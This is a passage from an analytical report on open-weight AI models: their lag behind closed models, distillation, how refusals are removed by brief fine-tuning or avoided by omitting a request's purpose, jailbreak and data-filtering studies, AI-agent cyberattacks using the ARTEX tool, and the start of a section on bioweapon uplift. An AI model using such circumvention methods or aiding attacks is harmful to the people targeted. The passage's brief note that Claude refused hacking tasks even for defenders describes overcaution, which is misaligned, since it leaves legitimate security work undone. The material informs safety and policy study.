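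Public comparisons also leave out models that closed developers have built but not released. The real lag may therefore exceed four months, according to Tech Jack Solutions' summary of Epoch AI's May estimate. The omission matters more for judging who is ahead in research than for judging the risk of misuse, since outsiders cannot use unreleased models.

Other features of the tests make open models look less capable than they would be in practice. AISI did not tune its set-up for each open model and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, although an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. One attempt at "The Last Ones" with Opus 4.6 costs $85, which would pay for about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Because an attacker needs only one success, the extra attempts would help, provided the model sometimes succeeds.

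The comparisons with safeguards switched off can also be misleading. They are the right way to measure what a closed model can do, but the public can't use the model that way. If a closed model's filters block most attempts to use it for hacking, an open model that is months behind may already be more useful to a criminal.

Finally, anyone can train a published model further. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. Outsiders with enough skill and computing power could have attempted something similar with GLM-5.2's weights, so tests at release may underestimate what a model will eventually be able to do.

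### Publication and cheaper training

Weights spread mainly when developers publish them, so the lag depends on business decisions as well as technical progress. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API, although both companies had published the weights of earlier models. If Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek also withheld the weights of new models, the lag could grow quickly even if Chinese companies kept pace in research.

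A developer can publish a strong model only if it can afford to build one, and building a model of any given ability is becoming more affordable. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's general index. Five months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about an eleventh of the computation, by Epoch AI's estimates. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative because OpenAI has not published the figure, but error is unlikely to explain the whole of such a large gap.

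Better algorithms and training data probably explain part of the saving. Companies that come later also know which approaches worked. But building the most capable model still takes enormous computing power, and Epoch AI sees the difference in spending on it as the main reason for the lag. American chip controls aim to preserve the US lead in computing power.

### Distillation

Distillation can also save a company money. Nobody seriously disputes that it works, but people disagree about how much it contributed to the leading Chinese models and whether their developers broke American companies' rules.

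In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later said that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model could have learned from them indirectly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

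If Anthropic's figures are right, they are good evidence that someone collected the outputs on a large scale. They are weaker evidence of how much the outputs helped, because a company could collect millions of answers and still make most of its progress through its own research. Outsiders can't check the account data. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit if people see their competitors as copyists, and the Chinese companies benefit from playing down any copying.

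Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on many standard tests but was far behind at building exploits. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and a company copying Claude's answers would therefore get few examples of that skill. If so, filters on closed models slow the spread of dangerous skills as well as preventing direct misuse.

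The theory fits the scores, but so do simpler explanations. Moonshot AI may have put less effort into exploit building or more into well-known tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance on AISI's ranges three months later also suggests that filters didn't hold the company back for long. That evidence is incomplete, since attacking a simulated network requires different skills from building a browser exploit.

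### Leaks and theft

Leaks have so far come from people who already had permission to use a model, as with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model, as Mistral's chief executive confirmed. Neither leaked model was the strongest of its time.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft at the end of 2025, but a company might not notice one or might keep it secret. A spy agency that stole a frontier model would also have good reason not to publish it.

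Model theft matters despite the lack of cases because it could eliminate the lag. Distillation and cheaper training take months and often produce a somewhat weaker model. A thief would get the original, possibly before its developer had released it.

### Lag as preparation time

AISI tracks the lag mainly because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in capability AISI had seen. In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared in November, so defenders had about seven months.

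Whether that is enough time to prepare depends on what an organisation has to do. A software company can often fix a single flaw in days, but a hospital or factory may take years to replace old equipment. The extra time is also of little use to organisations that cannot get or afford the closed model. Attackers can also learn from published fixes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. In such cases, the period that matters is the few days or weeks between developers publishing a fix and users receiving the update.

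The danger from open models can also grow while their lag stays the same. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch AI's general index in the spring of 2026. By October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 and two other closed models were ahead of it, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If open models stay the same number of months behind, the abilities people can download will rise as fast as those of closed models.

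Estimates for hacking may not apply to other dangers. AISI tested only hacking skills in July and warned against drawing conclusions about anything else, so governments cannot use its figures to estimate how long they would have to prepare for an open model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

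## Can safeguards survive once anyone can change the model?

Current evidence suggests that most safeguards do not survive. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off its external filters, and a small amount of further training usually removes its refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works much better, but researchers have shown this mainly for biology and in small models.

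### Filters around the model

Filters run as separate programs, so nobody can force a person who downloads a model to use them. They are still useful to people who want them, such as a school that runs an open model and has its own reasons to block dangerous answers. Casper and colleagues think filters can be very valuable to release along with a model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Mistral published a filter in 2026 called Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. It can help with accidents and careless users, but a criminal would not install it.

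Closed models' safeguards fail too. According to The Next Web, testers at the non-profit FAR.AI discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are wordings that get past a model's refusals on many subjects. They worked on two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from xAI. However, the developers can still patch both models.

### Why trained refusals come off easily

A model learns much of what its pre-training data contains about viruses or software flaws. Later refusal training changes when the model gives an answer but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. Someone who wants to recover the knowledge therefore doesn't have to teach the model the subject again.

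Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by how many training steps, or small adjustments of the weights, it withstands. Casper and colleagues reviewed published tests and found that dozens of steps were consistently enough to undo safety training. The best defences lasted several hundred steps when outside researchers attacked them. They write that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

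The largest models are harder to change. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework together.

Only one group has to remove a model's safeguards, because the altered copy spreads as easily as the original. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper estimated that Hugging Face held some 7,000 models that users had deliberately stripped of safeguards. This rough count came from a keyword search and did not separate powerful models from weak ones.

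### How GLM-5.2 behaves as released

Two organisations tested how often the unaltered version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refuses dangerous requests, and their results seem to conflict. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found no refusals, according to The Next Web.

| Tester | What the model had to do | How GLM-5.2 responded |
|---|---|---|
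| CAISI | Answer 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI | Build exploits for 10 known software flaws | Refused none |
| CAISI | Answer sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| SaferAI | Carry out offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses | Refused none |

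The likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 refuses requests that sound criminal but accepts the same kind of work when nobody mentions a crime. CAISI stated a harmful purpose in each of its 30 requests because much hacking work is also legitimate security work. In the exploit tests, the model received a flaw and instructions to exploit it, like those a professional tester might give. SaferAI's tasks probably resembled the exploit tests more than the 30 requests. The biology results fit this explanation less well, since GLM-5.2 held back on some of CAISI's questions, but the two organisations probably asked about different things.

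A criminal can therefore easily avoid these refusals without changing the weights, by leaving out the purpose of the request. But when CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on the openly malicious requests, GLM-5.2 still refused most of them. When the jailbreaks did change its answers, they often made them less detailed.

Safeguards on other open models also did little to stop testers. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the institute got past those refusals with little effort. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits in the joint British and American test.

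Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused SaferAI's hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. Such strictness also hinders defenders, who need to do many of the same tasks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

The comparison with American models also combines the protection built into a model with the protection from filters around it. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, as the public gets them, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without filters. If an American company published its model's weights, the model would lose whatever part of its advantage comes from the filters. CAISI describes its results for open models as a lower bound on how easy they are to misuse, because it only varied the wording of requests and never altered a model.

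### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learns the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full dataset and the others on versions without most of the biology that might help someone make a weapon.

Their filter works in two stages. First, a simple program searches every document for technical terms from a list. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small language model then selects which of the rest to drop. It was trained on almost 200,000 examples, including biology texts that experts had labelled. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. A stricter version skips the second stage and drops every document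 with two or more of the terms, including many harmless ones.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Scores on such tests can be misleading. Here, a model that always picks the longest answer gets 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that does not show the options together.

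On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with earlier kinds of defence. Further training on unrelated text, which a company might do for ordinary reasons, did not bring the knowledge back.

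Filtering the training data holds up better because the model never learns the subject in the first place. An attacker who wants the model to have that ability must find suitable texts and train it on them.

### Where data filtering falls short

A model whose developer filtered dangerous information out of its training data can still use that information if someone supplies it. In one study, researchers used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary with the question. A model connected to a search engine could find much of what its developer had left out.

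How much this matters is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can give a model a search engine can also search without the model, so it may add little. Human experts find answers online more successfully than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, though they knew of no study that had tested this in large ones. If they are right, a model that never learned biology would be little help with the biology it finds.

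The models could no longer use the supplied summaries when filtering was combined with circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Filtering may also work less well on larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in this experiment, and larger models may learn more from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses. A model might also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Companies rarely publish how much data they removed or how they checked the result, so outsiders can't tell why filtering worked in one case and failed in another.

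How well filtering works also depends on the subject. It seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for simple habits such as rudeness or obeying harmful requests, probably because a model needs very few examples to learn those. It also did poorly on narrow scientific topics. Hacking is especially difficult because the same knowledge helps attackers break into a program and programmers repair it, so a thorough filter might produce a model that is bad at both.

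Finally, the people who built the filtered models also ran the attacks on them, and defences often look weaker once outsiders try to break them. O'Brien and colleagues used longer attacks than the earlier studies they compared, and they published their models so that others could test them. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and a government or a large criminal group could run much larger attacks.

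### Moonshot AI's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI deliberately reduced the offensive hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, amid growing fears of AI-powered attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company removed hacking material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

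The filtering doubled the model's failure rate on this test, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3. The company still published a model that was much better at hacking than the one people could already download.

AISI's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks is consistent with this. The filtered model was still dangerous enough to worry about, although the filtering may have had some effect, since the unfiltered version might have done better.

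Moonshot AI also intervened later in training than O'Brien and colleagues did. It describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The new model therefore inherited everything Kimi K3 had learned in pre-training, including anything it had learned about hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account of the change frank and unusual for a product launch.

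The 81% figure is for the unaltered model. Somebody with enough computing power could train it on the kind of material Moonshot AI removed, or start from Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. The company's result of 90.5% suggests how far such training could go. Training a model with 2.8 trillion weights would be expensive, so the filtering probably hinders small criminal groups more than states.

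### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers can also try to fix a model after it has learned something dangerous. In unlearning, they train a finished model to lose specific knowledge. In tamper-resistant training, they try to stop later training from restoring what they removed, for example by simulating attacks and rewarding the model for withstanding them. Both would be far more convenient than filtering, because a developer who found a problem late would not have to repeat months of pre-training.

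So far, neither has held up well. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but other researchers have typically broken it within a few hundred steps. Casper and colleagues found the same even for methods built to resist tampering. In his talk, Casper said it was hard to overstate how limited progress had been.

Unlearning often seems to hide knowledge rather than erase it. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with circuit breaking, which was among the best existing defences. It worked about as well as data filtering when they only questioned the model, but the protection quickly disappeared when they trained the model further on harmless text unrelated to biology. A company could therefore remove the protection by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

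Safeguards also fail because developers usually train a model to resist a narrow range of attacks, and attackers can choose a different one. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so developers competing for users have little reason to adopt them. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison partly because earlier studies had found that it caused this damage.

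O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information. They had Claude rewrite biology papers with subtle or glaring errors and mixed the results into the training data. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone. The false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because they taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

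Companies had adopted little of this research by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards on open models from Google, Meta or xAI. The available methods performed so poorly that adopting them might not have helped much.

### Partial release and tracing

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open models safer. The problems involve training data, tamper resistance, testing, releasing a model gradually and tracing copies afterwards.

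Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, giving selected security partners access and delaying the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Some proposals would let people run part of a model while the developer keeps the rest. Users might hold most of the weights and rely on the developer for the final calculations. This is slow, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also encrypt a model so that it works only with the developer's help, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a modern language model has. Developers could instead tie a model to approved chips, but many users would not own them. A model under any of these restrictions isn't open-weight in the usual sense, so Casper and colleagues consider these restrictions only as steps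 toward full release.

Tracing methods could show where a model came from after someone has changed and renamed it. Researchers can compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other, or build a hidden mark into a model before release, though it is still difficult to make a mark that is both hard to notice and hard to remove. Neither method prevents misuse, but both could help people respond to it. A website such as Hugging Face could find altered copies of a dangerous model among the huge number of models it hosts, and investigators could identify a model that criminals had used.

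### What a test before release has to include

Some people think that testing an open model before release achieves little, because criminals will use altered copies. An article in Tech Policy Press rejects this argument because distillation or fine-tuning can also strip safety features from closed models. That is true, although a closed developer can inspect its customers' fine-tuning data. Testing altered copies as well would answer the objection better.

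The testers need the weights and permission to act as a capable criminal would, by removing refusals and training the model in dangerous skills. They should try several kinds of alteration. Casper and colleagues found that most studies had tried only fine-tuning, although compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards. Tests should also include changes made for harmless purposes, since most users who alter a model mean no harm. Testers should give the model a search engine and relevant documents, or they will overestimate the protection that data filtering provides.

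They should also record how much money, computing power and expertise each successful attack took. A safeguard that a student can remove in an afternoon is much weaker than one that takes a team of specialists months to remove. The number of training steps alone is a poor measure of effort, because steps vary in size and in the computing power they use.

Even a thorough test can miss improvements made to a model after it is published, when the developer can no longer add protection. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend more cautious limits for open models than for closed ones.

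OpenAI came closest to this kind of test in 2025. Before publishing gpt-oss, it trained the model to be as dangerous as it could, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing biological, chemical and hacking risks, but did not judge whether the company should publish the weights. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported such a test.

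Most developers of open-weight models seem to publish the weights without showing what happens when someone tampers with them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a RAND publication, proposed four evaluation approaches for open models and checked how many developers followed them. Of 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four, and most met none. The standard was the paper's own, however, and many developers had no chance to read it before releasing their models. Developers that did not meet it may still have done safety testing.

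### What would count as a durable safeguard

Casper and colleagues write that people can undo the safeguards in any model's weights with enough training on enough data. A safeguard's durability therefore depends on how much it costs to remove. A reasonable standard is that removing it should cost about as much as getting the dangerous ability another way, such as by training a different model or hiring an expert.

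Refusals fall far short of this standard, since removing them can cost only tens of dollars. Filtering the data before pre-training comes closest, because an attacker has to teach the model a whole subject, but nobody knows whether collecting the necessary texts would be a serious obstacle. A defence would also have to stay expensive to defeat when the attacker both retrains the model and gives it outside information, and no defence has yet done so. Outside testers would have to confirm these results on a model as large as the ones people use.

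A durable safeguard would also have to leave the model good at ordinary work, or users would choose another one. The availability of other models limits every defence described here. Several companies now publish strong open models within months of each other, so even a perfect filter in one would protect the public only until a competitor released an equally capable model without it.

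## Are freely available models making cyberattacks worse?

Freely available models are probably making some attacks cheaper and more common, but nobody has measured by how much. In the autumn of 2026, British and American agencies warned of a rise in attacks carried out largely by AI agents. The FBI reported that attackers using the best-known tool for such attacks relied mostly on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. It is unclear how many downloaded a model and how many used one through an online service. Criminals also misuse closed models, often with stolen accounts.

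### ARTEX

Much of the alarm concerns ARTEX, a program that uses a language model to automate hacking. The user types a goal, such as getting into a company's network. AI agents then choose commands, run them and use the results to decide what to try next. Security professionals use programs like this for penetration testing, in which a client asks them to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

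ARTEX is a program with public code, not an AI model. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that it works with almost any model, including Claude and GPT. "Open-source" in the title of ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) therefore describes the program, not the model behind it.

A Chinese security engineer published ARTEX on GitHub in the summer of 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The developer denied responsibility for their crimes and took the program down in October, but copies and modified versions kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

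The FBI's November alert, which the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted, describes some of the damage. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others broke into a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. In some attacks, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

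### What the official warnings reveal about the models

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said programs like ARTEX had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent when "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Such resellers sell access to a company's models without its permission. The NCSC did not say how many attacks involved open models and how many involved resellers.

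The FBI's alert of November 13 contains the clearest public evidence about open models. On ARTEX systems that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributed this to the models' abilities, low price and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the attackers were using open-weight models. The FBI did not say whether they used the published weights or DeepSeek's own API, which is cheap. Any attackers who used the API had accounts that DeepSeek could have closed, and they could have used the same model even if DeepSeek had never published the weights.

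The next warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), came on December 5 and described campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. "Super Intelligence" here means the kind of AI agents described in the November alert, not a model smarter than humans. The technical details concern the attack programs rather than the models. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were, and ThreatRoundup notes that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. Any link between these campaigns and open models is an inference from the November alert.

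Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. Attackers used ARTEX against Japanese financial institutions, so DeepSeek's models may have played a part, but the figures don't show which models were involved. The number of reports can also exceed the number of break-ins, because one break-in at a shared supplier can produce many reports.

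Investigators at private companies have seen similar attacks. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The article gives DeepSeek as an example of an easily available model that skilled attackers can turn into a powerful tool. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent, given very basic instructions, found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes. The article does not name the model used in that attack.

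### Attacks with closed models

Public evidence about closed models is more detailed, because their developers can see how people use them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, appeared in only one case, which involved distillation.

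In another study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It left out banned accounts that had too little detail to analyse. Across the 832 accounts, people used AI at every stage of an attack, from researching a target to causing the final damage.

Other companies have also found attackers using closed models. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed records from attackers' computers, which showed what they had typed into tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. Google examined Xantharox, a toolkit that criminals advertised as custom-made AI for hacking, and found that it ran on publicly available models such as Gemini, according to IT Pro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Criminals' claims about which model they use are therefore unreliable.

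These findings do not show that closed models cause more attacks than open ones. Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and Biasini's study was about cloud services. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring, which would mean Anthropic's data understates their activity. The FBI's evidence may be skewed the other way, because people who use ARTEX may prefer cheap models more than other attackers do.

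### Why an attacker might choose an open model

An attack by AI agents can involve thousands of requests to a model. An attacker using a closed model has to keep the requests from looking suspicious and may lose the account halfway through. An attacker who runs a downloaded model avoids both problems.

Open models can also be much cheaper, as AISI's tests showed. A low price matters most to criminals who attack many organisations at once and expect most attempts to fail. Some criminals already pay others for malicious chatbots, stolen keys or prompts that get past safeguards. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals could now build their own versions of these tools from GLM-5.2.

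Open models are weaker than the best closed ones, but many attacks do not need the best models. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were new. Attackers looked for forgotten passwords, exposed services and outdated software. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that even leading companies' models mostly used basic means when they got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Open models' lag of several months offers little protection to an organisation with weaknesses that last year's models could find.

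### Why an attacker might not

Open models' weaker abilities matter more against well-defended targets. Kimi 2.5, an open model from January 2026, was competitive with the best closed models on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws, according to an independent evaluation reported by Lawfare. An attacker who needs a previously unknown browser flaw would therefore have good reason to want a stronger closed model.

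An attacker can rent the hardware that the strongest open models need, or use an online service that runs them, but then has to deal with another company. The main options differ in how much they expose the attacker:

| How the attacker gets a model | Who could notice the misuse | Who could stop it | Main drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads an open model to their own machine | No AI company | No AI company | The strongest models need expensive hardware |
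| Runs an open model on rented machines | The cloud company, to a limited extent | The cloud company | Payments and accounts leave a trail |
| Uses an open model through an online service | The service | The service, though others may offer the same model | The service can read the requests |
| Uses a closed model with a stolen key or through a reseller | The developer, the key's owner or the reseller | Any of them | The model may refuse, and access can end suddenly |

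Many attackers seem willing to accept the drawbacks of stolen access. In November 2026, Amazon described groups that used ARTEX to steal the keys companies use to pay for AI models. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) and Greig both reported that the groups then used the stolen keys to run agents that searched for more. Google found that underground prices for stolen AI accounts had more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. In one case, an attacker used a leaked key to set up AI services and powerful computers at the victim's expense.

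The rising prices for stolen access suggest that open models have not replaced closed ones for criminals, since fewer would pay if a free model were just as useful. But prices could also be rising because more criminals are using AI of every kind.

Attackers can also combine models. ARTEX accepts many, so they can use a cheap open model for thousands of routine steps and a stolen account for the difficult ones. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected most groups to use or adapt both commercial and open-source models.

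### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share of vulnerabilities attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

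Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, the number exploited doubles when the total doubles, here to about 1,400. As late as November 3, however, the NCSC had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two organisations may have counted different things, and attackers may need time to use newly found flaws.

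Most recorded software flaws never lead to an attack, and a defender who finds and fixes one makes the software safer. The Linux kernel project, whose code runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone. Getting the fixes onto the computers that need them is difficult. An organisation has to learn that a flaw affects it, test the update and install it without interrupting its work. Many organisations also own equipment that nobody has maintained for years.

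Patching quickly can disrupt services. A series of American outages in November 2026 affected Microsoft 365, flights and banks. Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) found no evidence linking them to ARTEX, and Johnson reported that widespread patching of AI-found flaws appeared to be partly responsible. Waiting is also dangerous, because GLM-5.3, an open model, can turn a published fix into a working attack before users install it. On December 1, the NCSC urged organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

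People are also needed to check what AI finds. One UK government team ran its public code through six AI stages, each reviewing and challenging the previous one's conclusions. A team member still checked every line and dealt with the false alarms.

Defenders also use open models, as Hugging Face did against OpenAI's agents. A downloaded model lets a company analyse an attack without sending confidential records to an AI developer, and it is less likely to refuse to help when the material looks malicious. The security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend to people who want near-frontier performance on security work.

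### Does attack gain more than defence?

David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Attackers can let an agent try almost anything because they lose little if it fails, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network could do as much harm as an attacker. Chismon thought autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. Attackers also need only one way in, while defenders have to protect systems they may have forgotten they own.

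Defenders also have advantages. A software company can read its own code, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. Vetted defenders have sometimes received the strongest closed models months before comparable open models appeared. Current attacks are also easier to detect because agents try many things in quick succession, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. It said organisations could prevent nearly everything it had seen by following established security practice.

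Events so far fit Chismon's prediction, but they don't settle the matter. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), from the cloud security company Wiz, describes "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents over three weeks. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms could not keep up with demand, though others said the problem was less severe. Security companies profit when customers worry about attacks.

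The spread of serious flaws in October persuaded some defenders of open models to reconsider the risk. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the risks had started to materialise. But he thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working", as more people and money went into fixing the internet. He also warned against reading too much into cryptocurrency thefts, since the industry has suffered them for years.

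Organisations that can install fixes quickly will probably fare better than those with old equipment. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compared the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away dangerous undergrowth. If he is right, defenders could eventually benefit, but many organisations would suffer first.

Publishing a model's weights gives small defenders a capable model they can afford and run privately. It also gives attackers dependable access to abilities they would otherwise have to steal or obtain by deceiving a developer. Vetted defenders benefit less because they could already use stronger closed models.

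### What would show open models' share of attacks

The recent rise in attacks does not show how much open models contributed. Capable open models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, were available before September. ARTEX appeared shortly before the rise, which suggests that the new attack programs mattered at least as much as any new model. Closed models and the market for stolen accounts were also changing at the time.

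To separate these causes, investigators would have to examine a representative sample of break-ins, including ones without AI. For each one that involved AI, they would record the model and version, whether the attacker had altered it, and whether it ran on the attacker's own machine, a rented one or an online service. They could recover some of this from seized servers, since the FBI's finding about DeepSeek shows that attackers' systems contain such information. AI companies and hosts could add records of the accounts they ban.

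The answer would also depend on which attacks are attributed to open weights. Suppose investigators studied 100 break-ins and found that attackers used AI agents running on open-weight models in 30, but used downloaded copies in just 10 of those. Those 10 would have depended directly on being able to download the weights, though some of the attackers might have succeeded anyway with a stolen account or an older model. Published weights could also have contributed to some of the other 20, because they let competing companies offer the same model cheaply.

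## Could a downloaded model help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

A downloaded model could probably give some help, mainly with scientific knowledge and with working out why an experiment failed. Nobody has publicly shown that one can give an untrained person enough help to make a weapon. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models completed the core work no more often than novices with only the internet. But that trial used models from mid-2025, and the best downloadable models are now stronger.

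The evidence on biological and chemical weapons comes almost entirely from tests and experiments, and each kind covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. For cyberattacks, by contrast, investigators can study thousands of cases.

### The steps to a weapon

An attacker has to intend harm, know what to do, have the practical skill to do it, obtain materials, produce a usable amount and release it. Failing at any one step stops the attack, so help with one step matters most when that step is the attacker's only remaining obstacle.

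| Step | How a language model might help | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Probably little, though it could make a plan seem achievable | Almost none |
| Knowledge | Explains and combines published science | Many question tests, with high scores |
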